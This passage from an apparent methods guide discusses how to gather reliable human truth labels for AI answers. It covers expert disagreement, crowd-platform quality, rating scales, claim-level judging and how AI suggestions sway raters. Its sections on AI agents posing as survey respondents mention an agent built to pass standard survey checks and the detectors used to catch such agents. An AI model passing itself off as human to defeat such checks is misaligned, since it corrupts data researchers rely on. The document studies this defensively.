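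Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer and 13.2% where a separate panel had found no uncertainty. A team can therefore reduce some disagreement by adding details such as the patient's age or current medication before anyone rates the answer. The effect is limited, since these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

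Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently. Nobody showed a HealthBench physician the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own verdict on only 53% of borderline breast biopsies. Many of the criteria also concern what a good answer should do, which leaves more room for opinion than a question of fact. Physicians might agree more often on whether a stated dose is correct.

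### Gemini's raters and the rule against skipping

Contractors who rate AI answers cannot always skip subjects they don't know. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal guidelines for people who rate answers from Gemini, Google's AI model, through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* and Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* both rely on that report, so they count as one account. Under the old guideline, raters were to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new one read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note what they did not know. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful material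 that required a consent form.

Google did not dispute the change. It told Engadget that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure performance in aggregate. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were assessing only the parts they understood.

Google's defence is reasonable for a formatting score, as long as the rater's note stays with the rating. Techzine gives the example of a niche cardiology question reaching someone with no scientific background. If that person approves the layout and a later analysis drops the note, an answer with a wrong dose can end up with a good overall rating from someone who never assessed the dose. The rule against skipping also deprives Google of useful information, because a skip would show that the item needs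 a different rater. One contractor made a similar point, asking whether the point of skipping wasn't to pass the work to someone better qualified.

It is unclear whether the rule still applies. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) covers GlobalLogic's layoffs and pay but not the rule. General raters started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", most of whom had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work.

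Other US data workers describe similar problems. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, surveyed 160 of them, and 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to an estimated completion time felt it was often too short for accurate work. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and its respondents may not be typical. Employers can at least allow workers more time.

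### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

A specialist's answer can also be worse than the model's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from experts and each with a solution that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

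The team had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they looked closer and consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each of these cases, the expert's corrected solution showed that Astra's answer was right.

With 50 problems, each faulty solution in the key lowers a correct model's score by two percentage points. Errors in the key also account for a growing share of apparent model errors as models improve. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of the items and the key is wrong on 6%, with no overlap. The two then differ on 8% of the items, and a team that treats every mismatch as the model's mistake will be wrong three times out of four.

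Chandra and colleagues could find these errors because most of the answers were numbers, so they could easily see a mismatch and know to check it. When a rater labels a paragraph "false", reviewers have no such sign that something needs checking unless the rater also records why. Reviewing only the answers marked wrong also misses errors that the expert and the model share. Two people are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by accident, but an expert and a model can easily both call the same false statement true.

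Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of second look into a routine in *DeepFact*. They recruited doctoral-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on subjects in which the specialists had published. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained an error the researchers had planted. Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 (60.8%) correctly, even though they knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

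That figure shows that specialists overlook errors in their own field. The specialists in the test made 56 mistakes, and only 23 of the claims were true, so they must have misjudged at least 33 of the planted errors. The figure doesn't measure their accuracy on ordinary reports, where fewer claims are false.

The specialists then saw the verdict and evidence of an AI agent that had checked the same claims, and they could keep or change their own labels:

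| First verdicts | Claims | Expert right after review |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

After this review, the specialists were right on 115 claims (80.4%), up from 60.8% on their own. The agent alone was right on 72.7%. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised the specialists' accuracy to 90.9%. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the same claim again. But the specialists accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones, which suggests that experts are more useful for settling specific objections than for labeling long technical texts from scratch.

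### What experts cost and which items to send them

Experts cost more per hour than crowd workers, but not always more per item labelled. In *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021) paid two linguistics students €30 an hour as experts and crowd workers €1.20 per task. They found that eight to ten crowd workers per summary gave results comparable to those of laboratory participants. Ten crowd workers cost €12 per summary, while two experts working at the laboratory participants' pace of about 12 summaries an hour would cost €5.

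That estimate leaves out the meetings the two experts needed. Their kappa on overall quality was 0.228 when they worked separately and 0.637 after they discussed their differences. Iskender and colleagues acknowledge that such meetings tend to make ratings converge. Teams that hold them should report agreement from before the discussion, because the later figure doesn't measure agreement between independent opinions.

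Checking research claims takes much longer. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. That would be about $8.50 per claim at a super rater's $20 an hour, and about $170 at the $400 an hour that recruiters have offered lawyers. Few teams can pay $170 for every item, so they need a way to pick out the ones that require an expert.

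An item's text is a poor guide to whether experts will disagree about it. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disputed cases from features such as length and wording, and reached an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A method based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance. They cite a study of eye scans that reached 0.78, so prediction may work better for standardised images than for open-ended answers. Sorting items by subject is easier. Florescu and colleagues had a language model assign each term to a field and a person check the result, which was enough to send medical terms to medical students.

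Disagreement between cheaper judges is a better sign that a claim needs an expert. For Huang and colleagues' test set, specialists first had to check all 621 claims, but in three later rounds they reviewed only the disputed ones (361, 247 and 182 claims). The first pass took 65.5% of their time, and the three reviews took the rest. If they had checked a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, the final accuracy would have been 89.5%, close to the 90.9% from checking them all. If they had checked only a quarter, it would have been 76.2%.

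*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) applies the same idea to the labelling instructions. Researchers asked experts about items on which several AI models disagreed, and the models used the answers to revise the instructions. The revised instructions eventually outperformed a set that experts had written by hand.

Sending experts only the disputed items misses those on which everyone makes the same mistake. In the first DeepFact review, the specialist and the agent were both right on 64 test claims and both wrong on 16, a fifth of the 80 claims in these two groups. The heavy use of planted errors makes that share unusually high, but some shared errors will occur in any dataset. To find them, a team has to send experts a random sample of the undisputed items as well.

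Suppose lay raters and an AI model agree on 800 of 1,000 answers. The team sends experts the 200 disputed answers, along with 100 drawn at random from the 800 undisputed ones. If the experts overturn five of those 100, the best estimate of the error rate among the undisputed answers is 5%, or about 40 wrong labels. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

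## Choosing the platform and the population of raters

Teams usually recruit both lay raters and specialists through online platforms, and the same task can give very different data on different platforms. Some platforms admit many people who don't read the questions, and even careful people differ in what they believe. Most platform comparisons use surveys, not judgments of AI answers, so they mainly show which platforms supply people who pay attention.

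### Contradictory statements on three platforms

Asking people about two statements that contradict each other is a simple way to check whether they are reading. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, used 27 such pairs, including "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who read both should agree with one and disagree with the other, so the answers should correlate negatively across a sample. Kay ran the survey on Prolific, on CloudResearch's panel Connect, and twice on Mechanical Turk. The second Mechanical Turk sample contained only workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate (the share of their work that clients accepted) above 95%.

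The table counts only the correlations that passed a strict test of statistical significance:

| Sample | People | Pairs correlated negatively, as expected | Pairs correlated positively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | 100 | 21 | 0 |
| Prolific | 100 | 23 | 0 |
| Mechanical Turk, open to all | 400 | 0 | 26 |
| The same, after screening | 211 | 0 | 18 |
| Mechanical Turk, good records only | 600 | 0 | 26 |
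| The same, after screening | 232 | 1 | 7 |

Random clicking would have pushed the correlations towards zero. They become positive when many people give the same or nearly the same answer to every question. This habit damages truth labels more than random noise does. Suppose 40% of the pool marks everything "true", while the other 60% are careful raters who mark a false claim "true" 20% of the time. The share of "true" votes is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 52%, and a majority vote accepts the claim. Adding raters from the same pool makes that error more certain.

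Kay screened out people who answered in under two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. This removed 47% of the open sample and 61% of the sample with high approval rates, so a high approval rate did not indicate careful answering.

Kay concludes that data from Mechanical Turk "simply cannot be trusted", but Kay's samples come from a few days in 2024. Allen and colleagues' crowds came from the same marketplace and nearly matched a professional fact-checker, which they could not have done by giving every headline the same rating. In *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) cite reports that low-quality answers on Mechanical Turk rose sharply from mid-2018 and that attention fell again after the pandemic began. Anyone judging an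 old dataset therefore needs to know when workers labelled it as well as on which platform.

### Admission, resale and pay

Mechanical Turk relied mainly on approval rates to screen its workers. Cohen and colleagues explain that academic clients usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, however poor the answers, so a careless worker can keep a high approval rate.

Other platforms check more before they admit anyone. CloudResearch requires a government identity document and a matching selfie for Connect. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), lists identity verification and more than 50 pre-screening checks. A company that manages its own members can also follow them from one study to the next. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) say in *Reply to Westwood* that Prolific and CloudResearch track members' behaviour and devices over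 time, though one of the letter's authors works for Prolific and another has advised the company.

Tracking panel members over time is harder when a platform resells access to other companies' panels. Cohen and colleagues describe services that let many suppliers bid on each study, so two studies ordered from the same service may reach different people. Besides Connect, CloudResearch runs a service of this kind, which uses hundreds of sources that change from project to project. A team that orders a second batch of labels may therefore get them from a different population without being told.

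An older comparison shows how much screening can matter. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave one survey to about 500 to 575 people from each of five sources. They counted respondents as high-quality if they failed no more than one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, gave no meaningless comments, vouched for their own data, and had a unique account, internet address and location. (The researchers dropped the address and location tests for the students, who shared a campus.)

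| | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk via CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality respondents | 26.4% | 62.0% | 67.9% | 53.2% | 52.8% |
| Cost for each of them | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 | $0 |
| Mean age | 39 | 42 | 37 | 64 | 19 |
| Would vote Republican | 29% | 33% | 19% | 46% | 23% |
| Surveys taken in past week (median) | 15 | 40 | 13.5 | 5 | 2 |
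| Belief in conspiracy theories (1–5) | 3.26 | 2.46 | 2.61 | 2.43 | 2.56 |

The first two columns come from the same marketplace, and workers in both samples needed an approval rate of at least 95%. CloudResearch added its own list of approved workers and blocked duplicate addresses and suspicious locations. With those filters, the share of high-quality respondents more than doubled. Qualtrics, a survey company, passed the study on to other platforms without naming them.

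Pay for the task does not explain these gaps. Kay paid $1.15 on every platform, and Douglas and colleagues paid $0.96 on the three where they could set the amount. A platform's usual pay may still affect who joins and stays. According to Kay, Prolific requires at least $8.00 an hour and Connect $6.50, while Mechanical Turk's minimum was one cent per task.

The percentage of participants who qualify depends on how researchers define quality. In *Caution when Crowdsourcing* (2025), only 43% of Prolific participants and 10% of Mechanical Turk participants met its standard. The platforms ranked in the same order as in the 2023 study, but a team can't assume that either study's percentages show how many raters will be usable for its own task.

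### The ten-platform comparison of 2026

One of the largest comparisons is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, by Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues. They wanted to know how many respondents were AI agents, meaning software that completes a whole survey without a human, and how good the human answers were. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions on 10 platforms. They sorted the platforms into direct panels, which manage their own members; marketplaces, which pool respondents from many suppliers; and hybrids of the two.

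Direct panels did better than hybrids, and hybrids did better than marketplaces, on nearly all of seven behavioural measures of quality. These differences were several times larger than the effect of AI agents or of people answering with help from AI models. Direct panels charged more per respondent but cost the least per respondent who met a quality threshold. With the threshold at 90%, Bradley puts that cost at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces, about nine times as much. The ratio depends heavily on the threshold. If a marketplace charged $3 a person, for example, a cost of $74 would mean that only about 4% of its respondents passed. In Douglas and colleagues' study, the most expensive source cost about four times as much per high-quality respondent as the cheapest paid one.

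Gordon and colleagues looked for AI agents using six behavioural signs and an automated check of the environment in which each survey was completed. They flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged answers were low in consistency, comprehension and honesty (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026). Three AI chatbots that the team had take the survey outscored humans on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that most of the flagged respondents were older scripted bots, which follow a fixed routine, rather than agents built on language models.

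Prolific has a stake in these results. It runs a direct panel, funded the study and made the detector. Gordon and one other author work there, and a third author used to advise it. The remaining authors told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them for their work. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had built an AI agent that passed standard survey checks, declined to join the project. He objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the detector to them.

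Kay, who had university funding, and Douglas and colleagues, who took no money from any platform, both found far better data on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk, so the evidence for the ranking of human quality does not come only from Prolific. Douglas and colleagues also describe an earlier dispute over research by people tied to a platform. Researchers tied to Prolific had ranked it above CloudResearch, whose team replied that the researchers had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters. The Prolific team then added a second study with the filters on.

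The low agent rates have less support. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of 124 completed by people. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so a measured agent rate of 1% could consist entirely of false alarms. The more serious risk is that the detector misses agents designed to avoid it, since the trial tested only four commercial chatbots and one agent made by Prolific. The poor quality of the flagged answers does not rule this out, because they would look just as poor if the detector caught only the crude agents. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, so its rates may not apply to new accounts.

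Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) got much higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed their AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The rates were about 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026). If the tests caught every agent and wrongly failed 2.4% of humans everywhere, the share of agents on Prolific would be

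(0.06 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024) ≈ 3.7%

Careless people online may fail more often than those supervised in person, which would lower the estimate. The two studies disagree on how common agents are, but both found Mechanical Turk much worse than Prolific.

### People who misstate their country or language

Much of the data that researchers blame on bots may come from people. In research between 2018 and 2023, CloudResearch co-founder Leib Litman and colleagues traced most of the bad data to fraudulent users outside the United States (*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026).

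In one test, researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as the eggplant, which Indians call brinjal. Among workers with a history of poor data, 96% gave the Indian name. These workers also tended to answer "yes", which can help a person get into more surveys. They guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, a bias well known in humans. The researchers then invited workers suspected of being bots to video interviews and met real people, many of whom spoke little English. The Association for Psychological Science adds that Litman found Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale.

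The answers to one of Kay's side questions fit this account. When asked whether they were a large language model, 27% of the open Mechanical Turk sample and 34% of the sample with good records replied "English", perhaps because they thought the question was about the language they spoke.

Litman's company sells protection against such users, but the interviews are still strong evidence that many of them are human. The 96% applies only to workers already known for bad data, so it doesn't show how common such workers are. It also doesn't show that raters in India judge truth badly, because these workers had entered studies meant for Americans, often without enough English to follow them. The fieldwork ended in 2023, when AI agents were less capable than they are now.

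A short reading test in the language of the task screens raters for a truth-rating project more directly than a bot test or an identity check, because a rater who can't understand a paragraph can't judge whether it is true. CloudResearch found that people who hid their location behind server farms gave bad data on every measure, yet none failed a Captcha or fell for a trap designed to catch bots. An identity check at sign-up won't reveal that an account was sold later.

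Teams can also screen raters themselves instead of relying on the platform. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting broadly for a first study and limiting the main study to the people who did well. For truth labels, the first round could combine a reading test with gold questions, which are real task items whose answers the team already knows.

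### Differences among careful raters

Raters who read every word may still disagree because of who they are. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) explain that the choice of raters affects the labels when rater pools differ in a trait that is correlated with the answers. They note that crowd workers tend to be younger and better educated than the general population and to have lower incomes. Survey researchers often correct such imbalances by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Weighting helps measure what the public thinks, but the public can be wrong about a fact, and even a perfectly representative crowd would repeat its mistakes.

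The last row of the Douglas table is the closest these platform studies come to a truth-rating task. Respondents rated 15 conspiracy theories, such as the idea that some UFO sightings are staged, from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Mechanical Turk workers averaged 3.26, on the "true" side of the midpoint, while the other four groups averaged between 2.43 and 2.61. The gap remained after Douglas and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, income and education. Some of the gap probably comes from respondents who agree with any statement they are shown.

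The other columns are more reassuring. Qualtrics respondents were on average 27 years older than those on Prolific and more than twice as likely to vote Republican, yet their scores differed by only 0.18 points, which was no longer significant after the adjustment. But an average over 15 statements can hide larger differences on individual statements, especially if Democrats believe some and Republicans others.

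The New York group's working paper on fresh news gives a rough idea of how large such differences could be. If its 16-point effect of matching politics holds for other claims, moving from a pool that is 19% Republican to one that is 46% Republican would change the share of raters who believe a partisan falsehood by about 4 points (0.27 × 16). By its estimate of 3 points per decade of age, raters in a pool 27 years older would be about 8 points less likely to accept a false article. Shifts of this size would rarely overturn a clear majority, but they could decide the verdict when raters are almost evenly split.

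Teams that want older raters may have to accept less careful work. In Cohen and colleagues' study, three panel services supplied 94 people aged 80 or over, while three crowdsourcing sites, including Prolific, supplied only 3. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024) compared nine sources of participants, with 13,053 people in total. Samples with demographic quotas matched the population better, but the people in them often answered less carefully. Two attention checks near the start improved the answers without making the samples less representative.

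A rater's country matters most when a question leaves the place unstated. If a user asks which number to call in an emergency and the model answers "911", a careful American rater will mark it true and an equally careful British one may mark it false, because each is thinking of their own country. Adding the user's location to the task fixes this more reliably than choosing raters from one country. Fluency matters too, since a learner may miss the difference between "may cause" and "causes" that a fluent speaker would be more likely to notice. The platform studies don't measure how often either problem changes a truth label.

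The direct evidence on AI answers concerns raters' preferences. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), all researchers at Prolific, developed the HUMAINE evaluation framework and found that demographic groups differed in which AI models they preferred. These differences may reflect taste in length or tone more than disagreement about facts. Even so, a ranking of models by human preference depends partly on who did the ranking, and a reward model trained on one group's choices may predict another group's choices less well.

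Long experience of online studies does not seem to make people careless. Workers recruited through CloudResearch had taken a median of 40 surveys in the past week, more than any other group in Douglas and colleagues' study, and their data quality was second only to that of Prolific workers. The students had taken two and did worse. CloudResearch had picked its workers for past performance, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience. In a truth-rating task, experienced raters might also remember the answers to items about popular myths from earlier projects, which would make them look more accurate on those items than on new ones.

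### What to record about a rater pool

Later users can judge a set of labels only if the team recorded where the labels came from. Eckman and colleagues ask for the rules used to select raters, the raters' expertise and demographics, the instructions, and screenshots of the task. The platform comparisons suggest also recording the supplier, the dates and how the supplier admits people, since "recruited online" could describe both Kay's Connect sample and the Mechanical Turk one. If a service resells access to panels, the team should ask which ones it used and keep the answer with the data.

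The record should also separate what the platform verified from what raters said about themselves, particularly for country, language and expertise. The Survey Data Quality Lab, which tracks results across platforms, defines checks whose pass rates a team can report, including whether an IP address is in the target country, whether five or more people share the same coordinates, and whether two submissions came from the same device. A team should also report how many people it removed, because 200 raters left from an original 210 are a different group from 200 left from 500.

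A usable entry for a fictional project might read: "We recruited raters on Prolific from 3 to 9 March 2026. We limited recruitment to the United States, and the platform checked raters' identities. Of the 260 people who took a ten-item reading and fact test, 190 passed and 184 took part. We collected five ratings per answer and paid $14 an hour. Raters reported their own age, party and first language."

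Each label also needs a rater code that doesn't reveal the person's name or platform account. Later users can then see whether a few people produced most of the data, as about 20 did in the Mechanical Turk part of Bai and colleagues' project. They can also remove the labels of a rater who marked everything "true" and recalculate the results, even if the platform has closed and nobody can collect the labels again.

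## Setting up the judging task

Even a well-chosen pool of raters will give different labels depending on how much text they judge at once, the scale they use, the evidence they receive and whether they see a suggestion from an AI model. Several of these choices raise agreement among raters without making the labels more accurate.

### Whole answers or single claims

Suppose an AI model writes: "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. In 1903 she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921." The chemistry prize actually came in 1911. A rater who judges the whole answer may well call it true, because nearly all of it is. Splitting it into single claims isolates the date:

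| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw | True |
| Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891 | True |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | True |
| Pierre Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | True |
| Henri Becquerel shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | True |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry | True |
| Marie Curie's chemistry prize came in 1921 | False |

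The team must then decide how to score the answer. Under a strict rule, one false claim makes the whole answer false. Averaging over claims gives 6/7 (0.86), while averaging over sentences gives 2/3 (0.67). Treating the three physics claims as one would give 4/5 (0.80). *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that scores depend on the number of claims in this way, and that splitting a text into claims can change its meaning.

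People who label a whole text often seem to average over its sentences when they should apply the strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole text unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four datasets in which humans had given each AI-written summary a single label for whether its source supported it. Five language models judged the summaries sentence by sentence. On two datasets, the human labels were closer to the average of the sentence verdicts than to the result of the strict rule for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five.

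Depending on the dataset, 2% to 40% of the summaries that humans had passed contained at least one sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator reviewed 78 of these sentences and found that the source did not support 61 of them. These figures exclude any errors that only some of the models noticed.

Raters also give more similar scores when they judge smaller units. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings of 120 whole summaries with ratings of their individual clauses. On a 100-point scale, rating by clause reduced the standard deviation between raters from 14.0 to 7.8 on average, and from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of science fiction stories. Averaging explains part of the drop, since the mean of many yes-or-no judgments varies less than a single overall rating. Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order.

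Whether rating answers sentence by sentence improves agreement depends on what is being rated. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had six physicians rate answers to patients' questions, some as a whole and some sentence by sentence. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) on correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.9 for sentences, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. A sentence about side effects can be correct by itself, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. The figures for correctness may overstate agreement, because this version of kappa assumes that every label is equally common, and most of the sentences may have been correct.

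The physicians took 460 seconds to rate an answer sentence by sentence, compared with 239 seconds to rate it as a whole. Rating three sentences instead of six took about half as long and gave similar scores. Krishna and colleagues likewise found that judging half the clauses ranked summaries almost as well as judging them all. This shortcut works for comparing models but not for building an answer key. If one of six sentences contains a false date, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

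Splitting takes time too, even if a model writes the first draft. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), annotators spent about 36 seconds per sentence correcting a draft by Gemini 3 Pro and another 48 seconds settling their differences. At that pace, splitting the Curie answer would take about four minutes, before anyone checked a fact. The drafts can be good enough to need only spot checks. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a model had split out of 15 answers, in which one claim misstated the original and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. People also agree fairly well on where to split, with 92% agreement in *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026). Automatic judges such as Google DeepMind's SAFE split answers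 the same way, and a later section compares SAFE's labels with human ones.

Judging an answer claim by claim misses some faults. Resnick and colleagues point out that an article can mislead without stating anything false, for example by asking a question that suggests a wrong conclusion, so they asked workers how misleading the whole article was. A team concerned about this can add one question about the whole answer after workers have judged the claims.

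### Three levels, six levels or a hundred

For *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), Roitero, Soprano and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge the same 180 political statements on a three-level scale, a six-level scale and a slider from 0 to 100. Each worker used only one scale, and ten workers judged each statement on each scale. PolitiFact had already rated 120 of the statements on its six levels, and an Australian fact-checking unit had rated the other 60 on three levels.

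None of the three scales was clearly more accurate, and agreement among workers was very low on all of them, with an alpha between 0.07 and 0.13. But the slider was harder to use. On the slider, 22% of workers failed the built-in quality checks, compared with 12% on the three-level scale, and fewer slider workers finished the task. Many ignored the slider's extra precision, and 23% of all slider scores were exactly 0, 50 or 100.

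Workers could not reliably tell neighbouring levels apart. On the PolitiFact statements, the crowd's average ratings never differed significantly between one level and the next. When the researchers merged the six levels into two groups, true and false, the averages differed significantly on every scale. When they merged the levels into three groups, the two extremes were clearly distinct, but the middle group often was not.

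Some of this improvement comes from the larger groups, because a gap is easier to detect between two groups of 60 statements than between two groups of 20. Merging also did little to improve agreement among the workers. When the researchers converted finer ratings into coarser ones, alpha stayed between 0 and 0.15.

It is sensible to collect ratings on a scale of three to six levels and merge them into true and false afterwards, using a cut-off chosen in advance. PolitiFact's "half true", for example, has to count as one or the other, and the choice changes the answer key. Ratings from different scales should not be combined without a check, because the crowd's average ratings of the same US statements correlated at only about 0.55 to 0.6 between scales.

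Raters can also compare two answers instead of scoring one. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, tested this on answers written from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Their CrowdRAG-25 collection has 903 answers by people and 903 by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Five Prolific workers compared each of 1,352 pairs on seven qualities, such as coherence and coverage. Each combined label cost about $0.30.

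Alpha for these comparisons averaged 0.19. It rose to 0.41 after the researchers removed judgments from roughly the quarter of workers that a statistical model rated least competent. Workers who scored single answers reached only 0.21 after the same correction, though that test covered just 47 answers. The corrected figures are somewhat circular, because the model's competence estimates depend largely on how well workers agree with one another.

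CrowdRAG-25 provides no evidence about whether answers are true. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness because judging it would have required comparing each answer closely with its sources. One of the seven qualities workers judged is "topical correctness", but they rated it by choosing which response "better answers the query". A comparison alone also cannot establish ground truth, since both answers may be false.

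### What evidence raters see

Resnick and colleagues compared raters with journalists and found that those who only read an article did worse than those who looked for evidence. They also tested a cheaper method in which workers, instead of searching, reviewed up to four links that the searchers had found, including the most popular choices among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Both methods reduced partisan disagreement, but workers who searched for themselves agreed most with the journalists.

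The experiments on fresh news suggested that the value of open search depends on the results it returns. In the study of scales, no worker chose a source from beyond the first page of results, and the most common sources were Wikipedia and YouTube. Supplying the documents gives every rater the same evidence, but a poor selection can mislead them all in the same way.

Supplied documents can be long, so Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, tested whether summaries could replace them. They took 120 PolitiFact statements, 20 from each truth level, and found at least ten web pages for each statement. One group of 100 Prolific workers could open the full pages, while another 100 could open summaries written by Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta. Five workers in each group judged every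 statement on the six-level scale.

| | Full pages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings that matched PolitiFact | 31% | 31% |
| Averaged ratings that matched PolitiFact | 33% | 31% |
| The same averages, merged into true and false | 78% | 81% |
| Working time for 600 judgments | 23.7 hours | 20.5 hours |

The third row adds up the study's published counts, with "half true" counted as true. It shows how much merging levels can matter, since most of the mistakes on six levels did not confuse true with false. The mistakes that did were mostly false statements judged true. Workers with full pages accepted 21 of the 60 false statements and rejected five of the 60 true ones.

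Workers given summaries completed about 15% more judgments in the same time and agreed with one another significantly more, but none of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. Workers in both groups opened just one link per statement about 86% of the time, so the study mostly compares reading one page with reading a summary of one page. It does not show how well summaries would work for raters who read several sources, or how often a summary left out the crucial detail.

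### Showing raters an AI suggestion

The most direct evidence on how AI help affects truth judgments comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which Prolific workers fact-checked sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Nine groups of raters saw different forms of this help, and a tenth worked alone. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident, where it was right only 60.5% of the time.

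Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy. When the checker had judged a sentence correctly, raters with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. When the checker was wrong, they did no worse than raters working alone (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the checker was right but significantly reduced it when the checker was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

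Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that 80 crowd workers relied too heavily on a model's explanations when they were wrong. Showing the workers arguments for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance, but did not significantly outperform showing them search results.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how strongly suggestions influence the labels people choose. Raters assigned themes such as "vaccine hesitancy" to 200 quotes from community conversations in New York and 200 from Boston. Five people labelled each quote. For the New York quotes, different groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the screen. A control group saw no suggestions.

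When raters saw no suggestions, their majority votes included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect. Highlighting produced the most unanimity, with all five raters choosing 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% in the control group. Raters felt more confident with suggestions but worked no faster.

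Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of majority votes using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and extra labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unassisted votes and 0.79 against votes by people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Choosing themes is a matter of interpretation, so suggestions may sway people less on questions of fact, but a benchmark built from such assisted votes would favour the model that supplied the suggestions.

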